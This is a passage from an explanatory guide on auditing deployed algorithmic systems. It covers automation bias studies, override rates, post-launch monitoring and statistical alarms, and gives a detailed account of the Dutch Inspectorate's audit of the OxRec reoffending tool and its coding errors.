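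Each limit therefore needs a boundary that somebody can measure, a way to notice when the system crosses it, and a safe action to take when it does. Google's eye-screening system had a quality threshold, and the software checked every image against it. The trouble came from the action that followed, which was originally to send the patient to another clinic. Epic's advice about early blood counts is also a limit, and a hospital that adopts the model has to decide how staff will watch for sepsis until the result arrives.

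For the appointments model, the hospital could write:

- **Patients:** adults with at least one earlier appointment at the hospital.
- **Inputs:** notice in days since booking, from records less than 24 hours old.
- **Use:** reminder calls only, at least one working day before the appointment.
- **Capacity:** no more flags in a day than staff can phone.
- **Outside these limits:** the software shows no score, and the patient gets the standard text message.

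The software can enforce the limits on age, earlier appointments and missing data, but somebody has to talk to staff to check how the scores are used. An ODD covers only the conditions its writers thought of. The free minibus would make the scores worse without breaking any of the limits above, so the written conditions cannot replace collecting outcomes at the site.

### Accepting, repairing or refusing the model

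With local results and a list of permitted conditions, the auditor can recommend one of five decisions:

- **Accept** the model if it meets the criteria on the site's own outcomes, with enough cases to rule out a lucky result, and the staff can act on its output.
- **Recalibrate** it if it ranks people well enough but its probabilities are too high or too low. Choosing a new threshold belongs here too.
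- **Retrain** it if the ranking is poor, the inputs are still relevant and the site has enough outcomes to train and test a new version.
- **Restrict** it if it works for a group or setting that staff can easily identify, such as adult outpatients.
- **Refuse** it if no affordable change would meet the criteria, or if the site can't supply the inputs or the staff.

The country clinic required the model to flag at least half of all missed appointments and at least one in three of its flags to be right. In 1,000 appointments, 20 of them missed, the model would have to find at least 10. With 10 correct flags, it could make at most 20 false ones among the 980 kept appointments, which requires a specificity of at least 98%.

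The clinic can't reach that by raising the threshold. If the scores for missed and kept appointments both follow bell curves of the same width, a model with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have about 94% specificity at 50% sensitivity. It would then raise about 60 false flags for every 10 correct ones. Recalibration would not help either, because it doesn't change how the model ranks appointments, and the clinic has too few missed appointments to retrain the model. The auditor should recommend that the clinic refuse the model. A text message to all 1,000 families would reach the 20 who are going to miss their appointments, including the 8 the model fails to flag.

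## Checking how people use the system and what changes after launch

The city hospital's appointments model can improve attendance only if clerks phone the patients on its list. If clerks ignore the list on busy days, patients will miss as many appointments as before, however accurate the scores are. An auditor therefore has to find out what staff do with a system's output, and needs a way to notice when that changes, because staff, data and software all change after launch.

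### Finding out what staff do

The most direct method is to sit with the clerks for several shifts, including a busy one, and note what they do about each flagged appointment. People tend to be more careful when watched, so the auditor should also interview the clerks. Asking them about the last time they disagreed with a score is more useful than asking whether they trust the model.

Logs cover every case, including those nobody observed, but they are useful for this purpose only if staff record their reasons. ICO's *Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations to log each occasion when a reviewer overrides an AI decision, and why. To measure the tool's influence, the auditor can hide the score in a random half of cases and compare the decisions with those in the other half. If the decisions are equally good with and without the score, the tool isn't improving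 them.

Checking how people use a system can change how an auditor interprets tests of its model. *Context and Symmetry in Auditing* (Harvey, Moss and colleagues, 2026) cites research on judges who rarely used a tool that predicts reoffending, so tests of its scores revealed little about their decisions. It also cites a study of child welfare caseworkers who followed a tool selectively and offset some of its racial bias, so an audit of the tool alone overstated the bias in the final decisions.

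Auditors may need to visit more than once, because the way people use a system can change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes research in Kentucky, where judges at first changed their decisions in response to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. An auditor who visited only in the first few months would have overestimated the tool's effect.

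### The contextual audit

Harvey and colleagues propose a "contextual audit", which judges a system's outputs within the working practices that produce them. The auditor chooses one application of the system, observes and interviews its users, and studies its documentation and design history. Before running any quantitative tests, the auditor answers five questions:

1. What does the system capture, and what does it infer from that?
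2. How do people turn those things into inputs the system can read?
3. How do people decide what the correct answer is, and how did they decide in the past?
4. What do those methods assume?
5. How could the assumptions cause harm in this particular use?

The researchers tried this on a motion capture studio at New York University that records people's movements for games, films and art. Staff stick 41 reflective markers to a tight suit, 24 cameras track the markers, and software infers the position of the skeleton and the length of each body segment. The researchers trained with the staff for a day, then ran experiments there for two weeks.

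They found that staff checked the system by eye. Staff recalibrated the cameras if the figure on the screen had a stretched neck or a twisted limb, but if it "looked right", they trusted the measurements without checking them by another method. An error too small to look odd would go unnoticed. Feeding recorded marker positions into the software and examining the output would not have revealed this reliance on visual checks, or any mistakes in placing the markers by hand.

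The researchers also used the fieldwork and design history to decide what to measure. Motion capture is based largely on data from a few thin male bodies, so they compared results by body size and sex. They measured 24 people with both the cameras and a tape measure, and 12 of them again about a month later. Because tape measurements can also be wrong, they treated neither method as the truth, an approach they call "symmetry".

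The researchers found no significant differences by sex. The gap between the two methods was larger for taller people and people with narrower shoulders, but the researchers could not tell which method was at fault. They had also placed the markers themselves and lacked the staff's experience, and they call their results exploratory. The case study is stronger evidence that fieldwork helps auditors choose what to test than that the system is biased.

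### Human oversight as a claim to test

Organisations often respond to concerns about a system's errors by saying that a human makes the final decision. An auditor should test that claim. The EU AI Act provides criteria, although its rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that Article 14 requires a system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign this oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

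Even competent staff may be prone to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. It involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

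Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors were given the original suggestions, and the other half were given suggestions with errors that the researchers had inserted for three of the six cases. Assessors scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the AI.

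| | Original suggestions | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Cases with the right diagnosis in first place | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap in reasoning scores was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The age of the model, ChatGPT-4o, matters little because the researchers planted the errors. A bigger limitation is that no group worked without AI. Some doctors who agreed with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake on their own.

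*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a measure that avoids this problem. It counts the cases in which wrong advice changed a person's correct first answer. To use it, the auditor needs staff to record a judgement before they see the tool's output.

The size of the effect varies widely. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. But 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set were wrong, and the radiologists had first seen ten correct ones that built up their trust.

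Other studies found much less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weak or no evidence of it when experts did a task from their own job. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared samples from the US Military Academy and the general public, and found rates of following wrong advice of 9.0% and 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. An auditor should therefore count both kinds of mistake, using the organisation's own staff and cases.

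Better design may help. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and half of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Some doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, calculated from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, but the uncertainty interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be small.

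### What an override rate can show

VioGén is a Spanish system that estimates the risk that a victim of partner violence will suffer further abuse. Police can change its score, but Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that they keep it in 95% of cases. A summary of the audit in the AI Incident Database adds that officers intervene even less when they feel overworked. In Poland, job centres used a score to decide what help unemployed people could apply for. Early figures in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* suggest that clerks overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked time to consider the decision, and they also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody questioned it later. (Dutch probation staff have faced pressure to follow a score too.)

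No single override rate proves rubber-stamping, because the right rate depends on how often the tool is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that somebody who never overrides a tool with known errors is not reviewing it. Similarly, if a tool is wrong in 10% of cases and staff override 1%, they have corrected at most a tenth of its errors. An override rate far below the measured error rate is therefore a strong warning, but a rate near zero could be reasonable for a tool that is almost always right.

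Staff at Polish job centres accepted 99% of the profiling tool's results, which looks bad even without a measured error rate. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres said the profiling was useless in their daily work. Staff who think the tool is useless probably accept its results for some reason other than believing them correct.

VioGén is harder to judge. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that about 8% of women scored at negligible risk and 14% of those scored at low risk later reported further harm, but it isn't clear how often an officer could have recognised at the time that the score was too low.

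An override rate also doesn't show whether staff overrode the right cases. Suppose two offices each process 1,000 cases with a tool that is wrong in 100 of them, and both override it 50 times. Both have an override rate of 5%, even if one office corrected 50 errors and the other rejected 50 correct outputs.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that staff corrected | 45 | 5 |
| Correct outputs that staff changed to wrong ones | 5 | 45 |
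| Wrong final decisions | 60 | 140 |

Both offices have an override rate of 5%, but Office B would do better to follow the tool every time. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes a similar point about high correction rates. It recommends reading individual cases as well, and suggests checking the reasons for rejections and the time reviewers spend.

The auditor can test reviewers directly by planting wrong outputs among real ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* calls these "seeded faults", and the ICO suggests a similar exercise, which it compares to mystery shopping. If staff catch 24 of 30 planted errors, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 90%. Somebody must remove the planted errors before they affect a real person.

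### When a tool for sorting starts to decide

Oversight can weaken without anybody deciding to remove it. For *Meaningful human involvement*, the regulator ICO spoke to employers who used automated recruitment tools. Most believed the tools only supported their decisions. In one case study, a manager had been trained to review every candidate but concentrated on those the tool marked green, and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them.

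The ICO concluded that the manager was making real decisions about green candidates but accepting the tool's decisions about red ones without real review. Under UK law, those rejections count as solely automated decisions, so the employer has to provide extra safeguards. Many developers of these tools had not designed or marketed them for this use.

The Polish government also intended its score as advice, but it wanted job centres to make decisions in a more standard way. In many areas the computer's score became the final decision, while other offices treated it as one part of a broader assessment. An auditor who visited only one office could have reached the wrong conclusion about the others.

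To detect this kind of change, the auditor can compare how long staff spend on cases with different scores. The auditor can also check workloads. A manager with ten hours for 600 applications has one minute for each, regardless of what the training manual requires. At the city hospital, double-booking would first appear in the booking records, as two patients in the same slot, because the model would not have changed.

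### Feedback loops and supplier updates

A feedback loop occurs when a system's decisions shape the data that people use to judge or retrain it. For every 1,000 appointments, the hospital's model flags 150, and patients would miss 60 of those without a reminder. If reminder calls prevent half of those misses, the records will show only 30, and precision will appear to have fallen from 40% to 20% even though the model is working as well as before.

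Retraining on those records would cause the same problem as in child welfare, where successful help makes a family look low-risk. The hospital might stop phoning these patients, and they would start missing appointments again.

One solution is to leave a random tenth of flagged patients off the call list. If the hospital has 10,000 appointments a month and the model flags 1,500, then 150 of those patients get only the standard text message. Their attendance shows how well the model predicts, and comparing them with the other 1,350 shows whether the calls work. This would lead to about 30 extra missed appointments a month, so the hospital might do it for only two months a year. It could not ethically withhold sepsis alerts this way.

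If developers retrain a model on staff corrections, even one careless reviewer can also introduce errors into it. The ICO therefore expects organisations to log reviewers' decisions and have a way to overturn them.

A supplier can change a system even when people keep using it in the same way. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, describes workshops where participants said it was difficult to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and check new features before they go live. A supplier can also withdraw access to a model. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, disrupting more than 60 accounts.

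A deployer should ask for a contract that requires notice of updates and allows time to test them while the old version keeps running. It can also repeat the test every week with the same 500 stored cases. If a conventional model's scores change, somebody has altered the model or its inputs. A language model's answers may vary even if nothing has been altered, so the deployer should compare error rates instead of exact outputs.

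### A monitoring plan

Rao and colleagues found few trusted standards for monitoring AI after launch in their three workshops and review of 87 papers. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one participant said. They sort monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Human factors came up relatively more often in the workshops than in the papers, which may mean researchers have neglected them.

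Without a standard plan to copy, the auditor should ask for one written for the particular system. The hospital's might look like this, with limits that its managers have agreed in advance:

| What to monitor | What to record | Alarm | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and software | Every score, with its inputs, threshold and model version | An unapproved version, or more than 5% of a field blank | Hide the scores and send standard texts |
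| Staff actions | Who saw the flag, whether they phoned, and reasons for any override | Clerks phone fewer than 80% of flagged patients | Interview clerks and check their workload |
| Quality of decisions | A monthly review of 50 random cases | More than five mistakes | Review a larger sample |
| Outcomes | Attendance, with patients left off the call list counted separately | Precision below 32% among those patients | Check for a shift, then recalibrate or retrain |
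| Harm | Complaints and incidents, by patient group | Any serious incident | Investigate within two days |

The monthly review has to include cases where the clerk followed the model, since automation bias would appear in those cases. The reviewer should judge each case before seeing the score or the clerk's decision. Estimating an error rate requires random cases, but the reviewer can add a second group of unusual or disputed cases to look for rare faults.

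Some outcomes take much longer to observe than a missed appointment. The Allegheny tool predicts removal from home within two years, so nobody can fully judge a score from January 2026 until January 2028. Counting every child still at home in June 2026 as a wrong prediction would make the tool look worse than it is. Until then, the auditor can watch for changes in the inputs, using the stability index, and in overrides and complaints, though such changes can only justify an investigation.

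How often to check depends on how many cases the system handles and how quickly harm could build up. For recruitment, the ICO expects regular testing and monthly bias reviews, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*.

### Auditing as statistical risk control

Frequent checks produce false alarms, just as comparing many groups does. Among the 150 patients left off the hospital's call list, the expected precision is 40%, with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 150), or 4 percentage points. An alarm set to go off when precision falls to 32% would do so by chance in roughly 2% of months. With monthly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be more than 20%.

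Repeatedly testing the same growing dataset also raises the risk of a false alarm. If an auditor tests all the results so far after each new batch, accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the overall chance is about 14% with five equal batches and about 25% with 20. This is because a run of bad luck can trigger an alarm at any of the tests, even if later results would have evened it out.

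Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, propose treating audits of deployed systems as statistical risk control. The auditor turns each requirement into a measurable limit, continually estimates the risk that the system is breaking it, and intervenes when that risk becomes too high. They point to "anytime-valid" methods, which limit the false-alarm rate however often the auditor checks.

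One such method works like a bet against the system. Suppose a benefits agency promises that no more than 10% of its decisions are wrong, and an auditor reviews randomly chosen decisions one at a time. The auditor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 2 after each wrong decision and by 8/9 after each correct one, and raises the alarm if it reaches 20. If exactly 10% of decisions are wrong, the average multiplier is:

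0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1

The score therefore does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, or 5%. If 20% of decisions are wrong, the score tends to grow and will typically reach 20 after about 70 reviews. The auditor can check the score after every case and stop as soon as the alarm goes off.

This is a good way to monitor a clear limit, but it doesn't help the auditor choose one. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica found a racial disparity in its false positive rates, and the developer replied that the scores were fair by another measure, calibration across groups. More data could not have settled which measure mattered. The Vadlamani paper is a research proposal, so it provides no evidence yet that the approach prevents harm. Missing or delayed outcomes would still slow the approach down.

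### Changes that require a new audit

An alarm may lead only to a repair, but some changes undermine the original audit. The monitoring plan should list these changes before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to argue that a particular one is minor.

| Change | What to audit again |
|---|---|
| Staff take a new action based on the output, such as double-booking | Purpose, including the law and the cost of errors |
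| The developer retrains the model, or the supplier replaces it | Data, tests and code, then results at the site |
| The system covers a new site, group of people or type of equipment | Deployment context |
| The threshold changes, or the workload per reviewer rises sharply | Error costs and human oversight |
| The same alarm returns after a repair, or somebody suffers serious harm | The suspected cause, then any earlier check that should have caught it |

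The plan should also require a new audit at regular intervals, perhaps every two years, even if none of these things happens. Ten small changes to forms, staffing and software could each fall below the limits but together leave the hospital with a different system from the one the auditor approved.

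## A full audit example: the Dutch probation service's reoffending score

Dutch prosecutors and judges ask the probation service for advice about suspects and convicted people, for instance on whether treatment or a ban from a certain area would make a new offence less likely. In 2018 the service adopted OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, which uses 13 facts about a person, such as age, income and drug use, to calculate the chance that they will reoffend within one or two years. Officers must include the score in their advice, and they use the tool about 43,500 times a year.

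The Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) audited OxRec, the probation service's reoffending score, between January and October 2025 and concluded that the service had never applied it correctly. The inspectorate's report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("High-risk use of algorithms"), published on 12 February 2026, covers the whole audit from question to advice. OxRec's developers have published its formula, so outsiders can recalculate some of the results.

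### Question, criteria and evidence

The auditors' main question was whether the probation service, which consists of three organisations, uses algorithms responsibly. They first asked which algorithms it used and received a list of seven, including one that matches people with places to do community service. They chose four for closer study because officers have to use them and the results reach the courts. These were OxRec and three tools for men suspected or convicted of sex offences: STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007.

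The Inspectorate took its criteria from its own assessment framework, which has six themes, and from data protection law, the EU AI Act and guidance on discrimination.

| Theme | Main evidence | Finding on OxRec |
|---|---|---|
| Technical robustness | Scientific studies, source code, version history, a simulation | Wrong calculations since 2018, and a poor fit with the people scored |
| Privacy | The service's privacy assessment of its advice process | No mention of algorithms, although the law requires an assessment of them |
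| Transparency | Published formula, advice reports, court rulings | Mostly good, but officers cannot see which facts drove a score |
| Non-discrimination | Human rights guidance, interviews with outside experts | Two variables used without the required justification |
| Human control | Training material, usage figures, interviews with five officers | A risk that officers follow the score too readily |
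| Governance | Policies, interviews with managers and privacy staff | Nobody clearly responsible for testing and upkeep |

Most of these themes are broad, but the technical one allowed an exact test, because the auditors had access to the code and could compare it with the published formula.

The audit dealt less with purpose. The Inspectorate did not judge the scientific quality of the algorithms or ask whether courts should receive a reoffending score at all. The developers, Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, write in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (2019) that it is uncertain how far risk assessment tools have improved outcomes. They knew of only one randomised trial, which added a different kind of tool to the care of psychiatric outpatients. Overall crime was no lower with the tool, and violent crime was worse.

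### A Swedish formula for Dutch cases

OxRec's intended purpose was narrower than its Dutch use. Fazel, Chang and colleagues built it to help with decisions at release, such as who might benefit from drug or alcohol treatment (*The prediction of violent reoffending on release from prison*, 2016). They fitted the formula to data on 37,100 people who had left Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch service uses it for prisoners, for convicted people who never went to prison and for suspects who have not been convicted.

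Before the launch, the service asked the developers to validate OxRec on Dutch data. Fazel and colleagues used the records of 9,072 prisoners and 6,329 non-prisoners from 2011 and 2012. Within two years, 44% of the prisoners and 28% of the non-prisoners had reoffended, compared with 59% of the Swedish prisoners, so the original formula predicted far too many offences. The developers recalibrated the formula, without retraining it, by lowering the baseline risk and multiplying the combined effect of all the variables by a single number. Drug use, for example, therefore still has the same weight relative to age as in the formula for Swedish prisoners.

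According to the Inspectorate, the AUC fell from 0.75 ("reasonable") in Sweden to 0.68 ("limited") in the Netherlands. The developers can fairly reply that other tools often do no better in real use. Fazel and colleagues cite field studies of rival tools with AUCs from 0.55 to 0.67. They also found that OxRec ranked Dutch non-prisoners about as well as prisoners. OxRec did fairly well in England too, where *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports an AUC of 0.71 for 1,770 people.

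The ranking therefore remained fairly accurate outside Sweden, but a score with this AUC is a weak basis for a statement about one person. In OxRec, a risk of general reoffending is low below 30%, medium from 30% to 50%, and high above that. For violent reoffending, the boundaries are 10% and 30%. In the Dutch validation, 60% of the prisoners rated high risk for general reoffending did reoffend, but only 27% of those rated high risk for violent reoffending committed another violent offence.

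All the non-prisoners in the validation sample had at least one previous conviction, so the validation did not test how OxRec performs for a suspect without one. The developers warned that the tool gives a single assessment on release and can't monitor risk in the community, yet the Dutch service also fills it in during supervision.

Definitions also changed for 11 of the 13 variables. In Sweden, people counted as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch officers also count voluntary work and caring for children, so an unpaid volunteer gets the same lower score as someone with a job. For alcohol misuse, the Swedish data used psychiatric diagnoses, while the Dutch validation used a questionnaire item about "drinking a lot". Fazel and colleagues thought these differences might have contributed to the weaker results and recommended more precise definitions for future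 use. The service could have retrained the formula on the data it had collected since 2018, but never did.

### How each error moves a score

The recalibrated tool has one formula for detained people and another for everyone else. In both, *x* is the sum of the effects of a person's characteristics, and exp(*y*) means *e*, about 2.718, to the power *y*. Fazel and colleagues give these formulas for the chance of any reoffending within two years, with one term simplified here:

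detained: 1 − 0.4450^exp(0.8604 × (*x* − 0.0392))

not detained: 1 − 0.5612^exp(0.7741 × (*x* − 0.0392))

The service's software swapped the two formulas, applying the first to people who had not been in detention and the second to those who had. If *x* is 0, a detained person should score 54.3% (high) but got 42.9% (medium), while someone who had not been in detention got 54.3% instead of 42.9%. A non-detained person whose correct score was 28%, the average reoffending rate for that group, would have received 35% and moved from low to medium.

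The software also treated people detained for less than six months as not detained. Because the formulas were swapped, it then gave them the one for detained people, which was correct, so the two errors cancelled out for this group. Fixing only the swap would give everyone in the group the wrong formula. In the Dutch validation, 78% of prisoners whose length of detention was known had served less than six months.

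For general reoffending, drug use should add 0.571 to *x*, but the software added 0.512. If a detained drug user's correct sum was 0, this error alone would lower the score from 54.3% to 52.5%. This error and the swap together would lower it to 41.5%.

**Severe mental illness.** The original tool raised the predicted risk for people with conditions such as psychosis. The Dutch validation had no data on this, so the developers left the variable out. The service's software treats everybody as if they have no such illness, and officers cannot correct it. The omission barely changes the average score, since only 3% of the Swedish prisoners had such a diagnosis, but it makes the score too low for people who are ill. The published notes mark this omission only for the violent-reoffending formulas.

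**Migration background.** The service had this variable removed because using it would have meant treating people differently by ethnicity, in breach of the Dutch constitution. Everyone now gets 30.75% of the variable's effect (the 0.0392), because about that share of the Swedish prisoners were immigrants. The Swedish formula linked being an immigrant to a lower risk, so averaging the effect raises immigrants' scores and lowers everyone else's. If all other effects add up to 0, the formula for detained people would give an immigrant 51.6% and a non-immigrant 55.5% with the variable included. The service's version gives both 54.3%.

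The Inspectorate accepts that developers can have good reasons to leave out a variable, but objects to this method when a tool scores individuals. The effects of the variables in a formula depend on one another, so developers should retrain the formula after removing any variable.

The auditors found the coding errors by reading the program and its functional design, and the version history showed that the errors dated from the launch. A few known-answer tests based on the published formula could have caught the swap in 2018. The formula was public for years, but outsiders could not see that the live software deviated from it.

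Among non-detained people, the swap made scores too high without changing their order, so a calibration check would have revealed it but the AUC would not. Counting the "high" scores in this group might also have revealed it. Fazel and colleagues noted that very few non-prisoners had a predicted risk of general reoffending above 50%, so a large number of "high" scores should have looked suspicious.

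### What the 21% figure means

To measure the combined effect of the errors, the auditors created a dataset with every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million. They calculated the score for each combination twice, once with the intended formula and once the way the service's software did, and compared the resulting risk categories.

| Category from the service's software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
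|---|---|---|
| Same as intended | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For general reoffending, 75% of the combinations scored too low, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. The rest scored too high, by an average of 6.2 points, and some errors in both directions exceeded 15 points. The errors for violent reoffending were smaller, mostly about one point, because the two violence formulas that were swapped are more alike.

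The Inspectorate writes that OxRec would have reached a different category in about 21% of "cases", but its appendix describes a list of all possible combinations and mentions no weighting by how often each one occurs. The 21% is therefore a share of combinations, and the share of people could be much higher or lower. For example, if a tool gets two of ten possible combinations wrong, but those two together describe only one person in 50, then 20% of combinations are wrong and 2% of people get a wrong result. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply 21% by 43,500 to get about 9,000 wrong categories a year.

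Because of the missing weights, the finding that most wrong scores were too low may not hold for real people. OxRec has four categories for length of detention, three of which cover six months or more. If the simulation counted all four equally, 75% of its detained combinations had these long detentions, compared with 22% of the prisoners in the Dutch validation. The swap lowered the scores of people with long detentions, who made up only 13% of everyone in the validation, and raised the scores of people who had not been in detention, who made up 41%. If the service's current caseload is similar, the swap raised more people's scores than it lowered.

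The simulation's definition of a correct score is also debatable. The intended version includes migration background and severe mental illness, but the Dutch validation had no data on either, so it did not test that version. The service also could not lawfully have used migration background. Some of the 21% therefore reflects differences from a tool the service could not lawfully have run. The error involving migration background also helps explain why the Inspectorate found that no score was exactly right, because it is the only error that affects everybody.

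Finally, the simulation compared the software with a formula and didn't check who went on to reoffend. It is good evidence that the service installed the tool wrongly, but it can't show how accurate the live scores were. An auditor could answer both questions with the service's records, by recalculating the scores of everyone assessed in 2022 and 2023 and comparing the original and recalculated scores with later convictions.

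### How officers used the score

The service describes OxRec as a "mirror" for officers' own judgement. It wants to stop them from relying on gut feeling. Officers rarely learn whether the people they assess go on to reoffend. In its training material, the service tells officers they may depart from the score if they give reasons.

Other parts of the process push officers towards the score. The software automatically puts the percentage and the category into the report, then immediately asks for the officer's final judgement. The Inspectorate saw a risk of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. In a training podcast, officers heard that their judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. The podcast also suggested that officers who think the risk is medium when OxRec rates it low should check whether the percentage is only a point or two below the boundary, and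 adjust their judgement accordingly.

The auditors interviewed five officers. Some said the score counted as much as their own assessment, left them with less to think through and justify, or sometimes settled doubtful cases. Others said they still had to give full reasons and could certainly disagree with the score. Five interviews can show that a practice exists but not how common it is.

Officers' final judgements matched OxRec's category in 78% of assessments in 2023 and 2024. Some agreement is natural, because both rely on facts such as criminal record and drug use. The Inspectorate acknowledges that it cannot tell what officers would have concluded without the score. It also cites research from the university VU Amsterdam, in which the score and the person's criminal record most influenced officers' judgement of general risk. The score was the strongest factor in their judgement of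 the risk of violence.

The three tools for sex offences had no coding errors, and officers agreed with their results even more often, in 82.1% of cases. But the software did not calculate the combined result that the manuals require when officers use more than one of these tools. The labels could also mislead, because the risk category "high" starts at 19.6% in STATIC-99R but at 50% for general reoffending in OxRec, and officers see no percentage for the sex-offence tools.

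### The 2020 warning about discrimination

In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned in a Dutch law journal that OxRec might lead to ethnic profiling. The tool uses a neighbourhood score based on a person's postcode, and some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background. The neighbourhood score could therefore partly stand in for ethnicity, even though the service had removed ethnicity as a variable.

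In the Dutch lower house document *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP)* (Tweede Kamer, 2020), the minister answered that the neighbourhood score selects people by socio-economic status rather than ethnicity and makes the predictions more reliable. The minister also called OxRec's accuracy normal for such tools, citing the 2019 validation. That study had tested the published formula, but by then the service had been running a different version for two years.

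The Inspectorate used guidance from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which lists both neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. An organisation may use such variables only if it shows that they substantially improve the tool, that no reasonable alternative exists, and that the benefits outweigh the harm. The service had not compared OxRec with a version without them. In its defence, it had argued that the neighbourhood score moves a prediction by only 0 to 2 points on average, which made the first condition harder to meet. The Inspectorate concluded that both variables were prohibited.

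The auditors found that justification was missing, but they did not measure whether people with a migration background received higher scores than others with the same later record. The audit therefore does not show how much discrimination there was. The government said in March 2026, in answers printed in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (2026), that the service was investigating and would remove a variable only if it led to an unjustified distinction.

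### The dispute over whether OxRec is AI

The service told the auditors that OxRec is not an AI system because it does not keep learning. For that reason, the service had done nothing to prepare for the EU AI Act. The Inspectorate disagreed. Under the Act's definition, an AI system "may" adapt after deployment but doesn't have to. The more important criterion is that it infers from its inputs how to generate an output. OxRec's developers obtained its parameters by fitting a regression to the records of prisoners whose later convictions they knew, which the auditors classed as supervised machine learning. The auditors did not count the three sex-offence tools as AI, because people had devised the scoring rules.

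If that reading is right, OxRec comes close to being banned, because the Act prohibits systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely by profiling them. The Inspectorate considers OxRec high-risk rather than prohibited because an officer makes the final assessment and also uses other information. Most of the high-risk duties would apply from August 2030, because OxRec was already in use. The Inspectorate's argument would be much weaker if officers simply adopted the score instead of making their own assessments, an area where the audit found weaknesses.

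The government has not settled whether the Act applies. Its reply, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), says only that the service will examine the question. The coding errors would matter just as much if the Act did not apply.

### Advice, repair and suspension

The Inspectorate considered it logical to repair the errors as soon as possible, and to suspend OxRec if that would take long. It softened this advice by adding that it had not studied the effect of a suspension, which the service expected to be very disruptive. Its five formal recommendations were to:

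- set up proper governance for algorithms;
- validate the tools regularly and retrain those that are AI;
- verify the software, including after every change;
- meet the legal requirements;
- report on progress every six months.

The auditors had warned the service's directors in July 2025, but the suspension began on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026), the government explains that officers needed new working arrangements first and that it did not think an earlier suspension would have been responsible. At the usual rate, officers would have filled in OxRec about 25,000 times in those seven months.

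The service repaired the swapped formulas in the autumn of 2025. The Ministry of Justice and Security mentions other adjustments too, but does not say whether they included the six-month rule, so an auditor should check that first. It has promised a full check of the software before any restart. In the meantime, officers assess the risk of reoffending without OxRec, for example by having a second officer review the advice. The service wants to use the tool again once it has made all the improvements. In March 2026 the government gave no date for this, but expected to report to parliament in the autumn.

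The largest gap in the audit concerns the effect on people. The Inspectorate did not examine how far the wrong scores changed officers' advice, or how prosecutors and judges used that advice. The auditors did find OxRec in 97 published rulings, so the scores reached the courts. An internal briefing for the responsible minister, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), acknowledges that probation advice influences decisions such as whether to detain a suspect before trial.

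The government told parliament that it knew of no case in which an algorithm had demonstrably led to an unjustly heavy sentence, but this is weak reassurance because nobody has looked for one. It also argued that nobody can reconstruct an officer's judgement afterwards. That is true, but if the service has kept the inputs, it can still recalculate every score since 2018, list the people whose category would have been different, and review the advice in those cases. The 97 rulings would be a manageable place to start.

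## Auditing general-purpose models and agents

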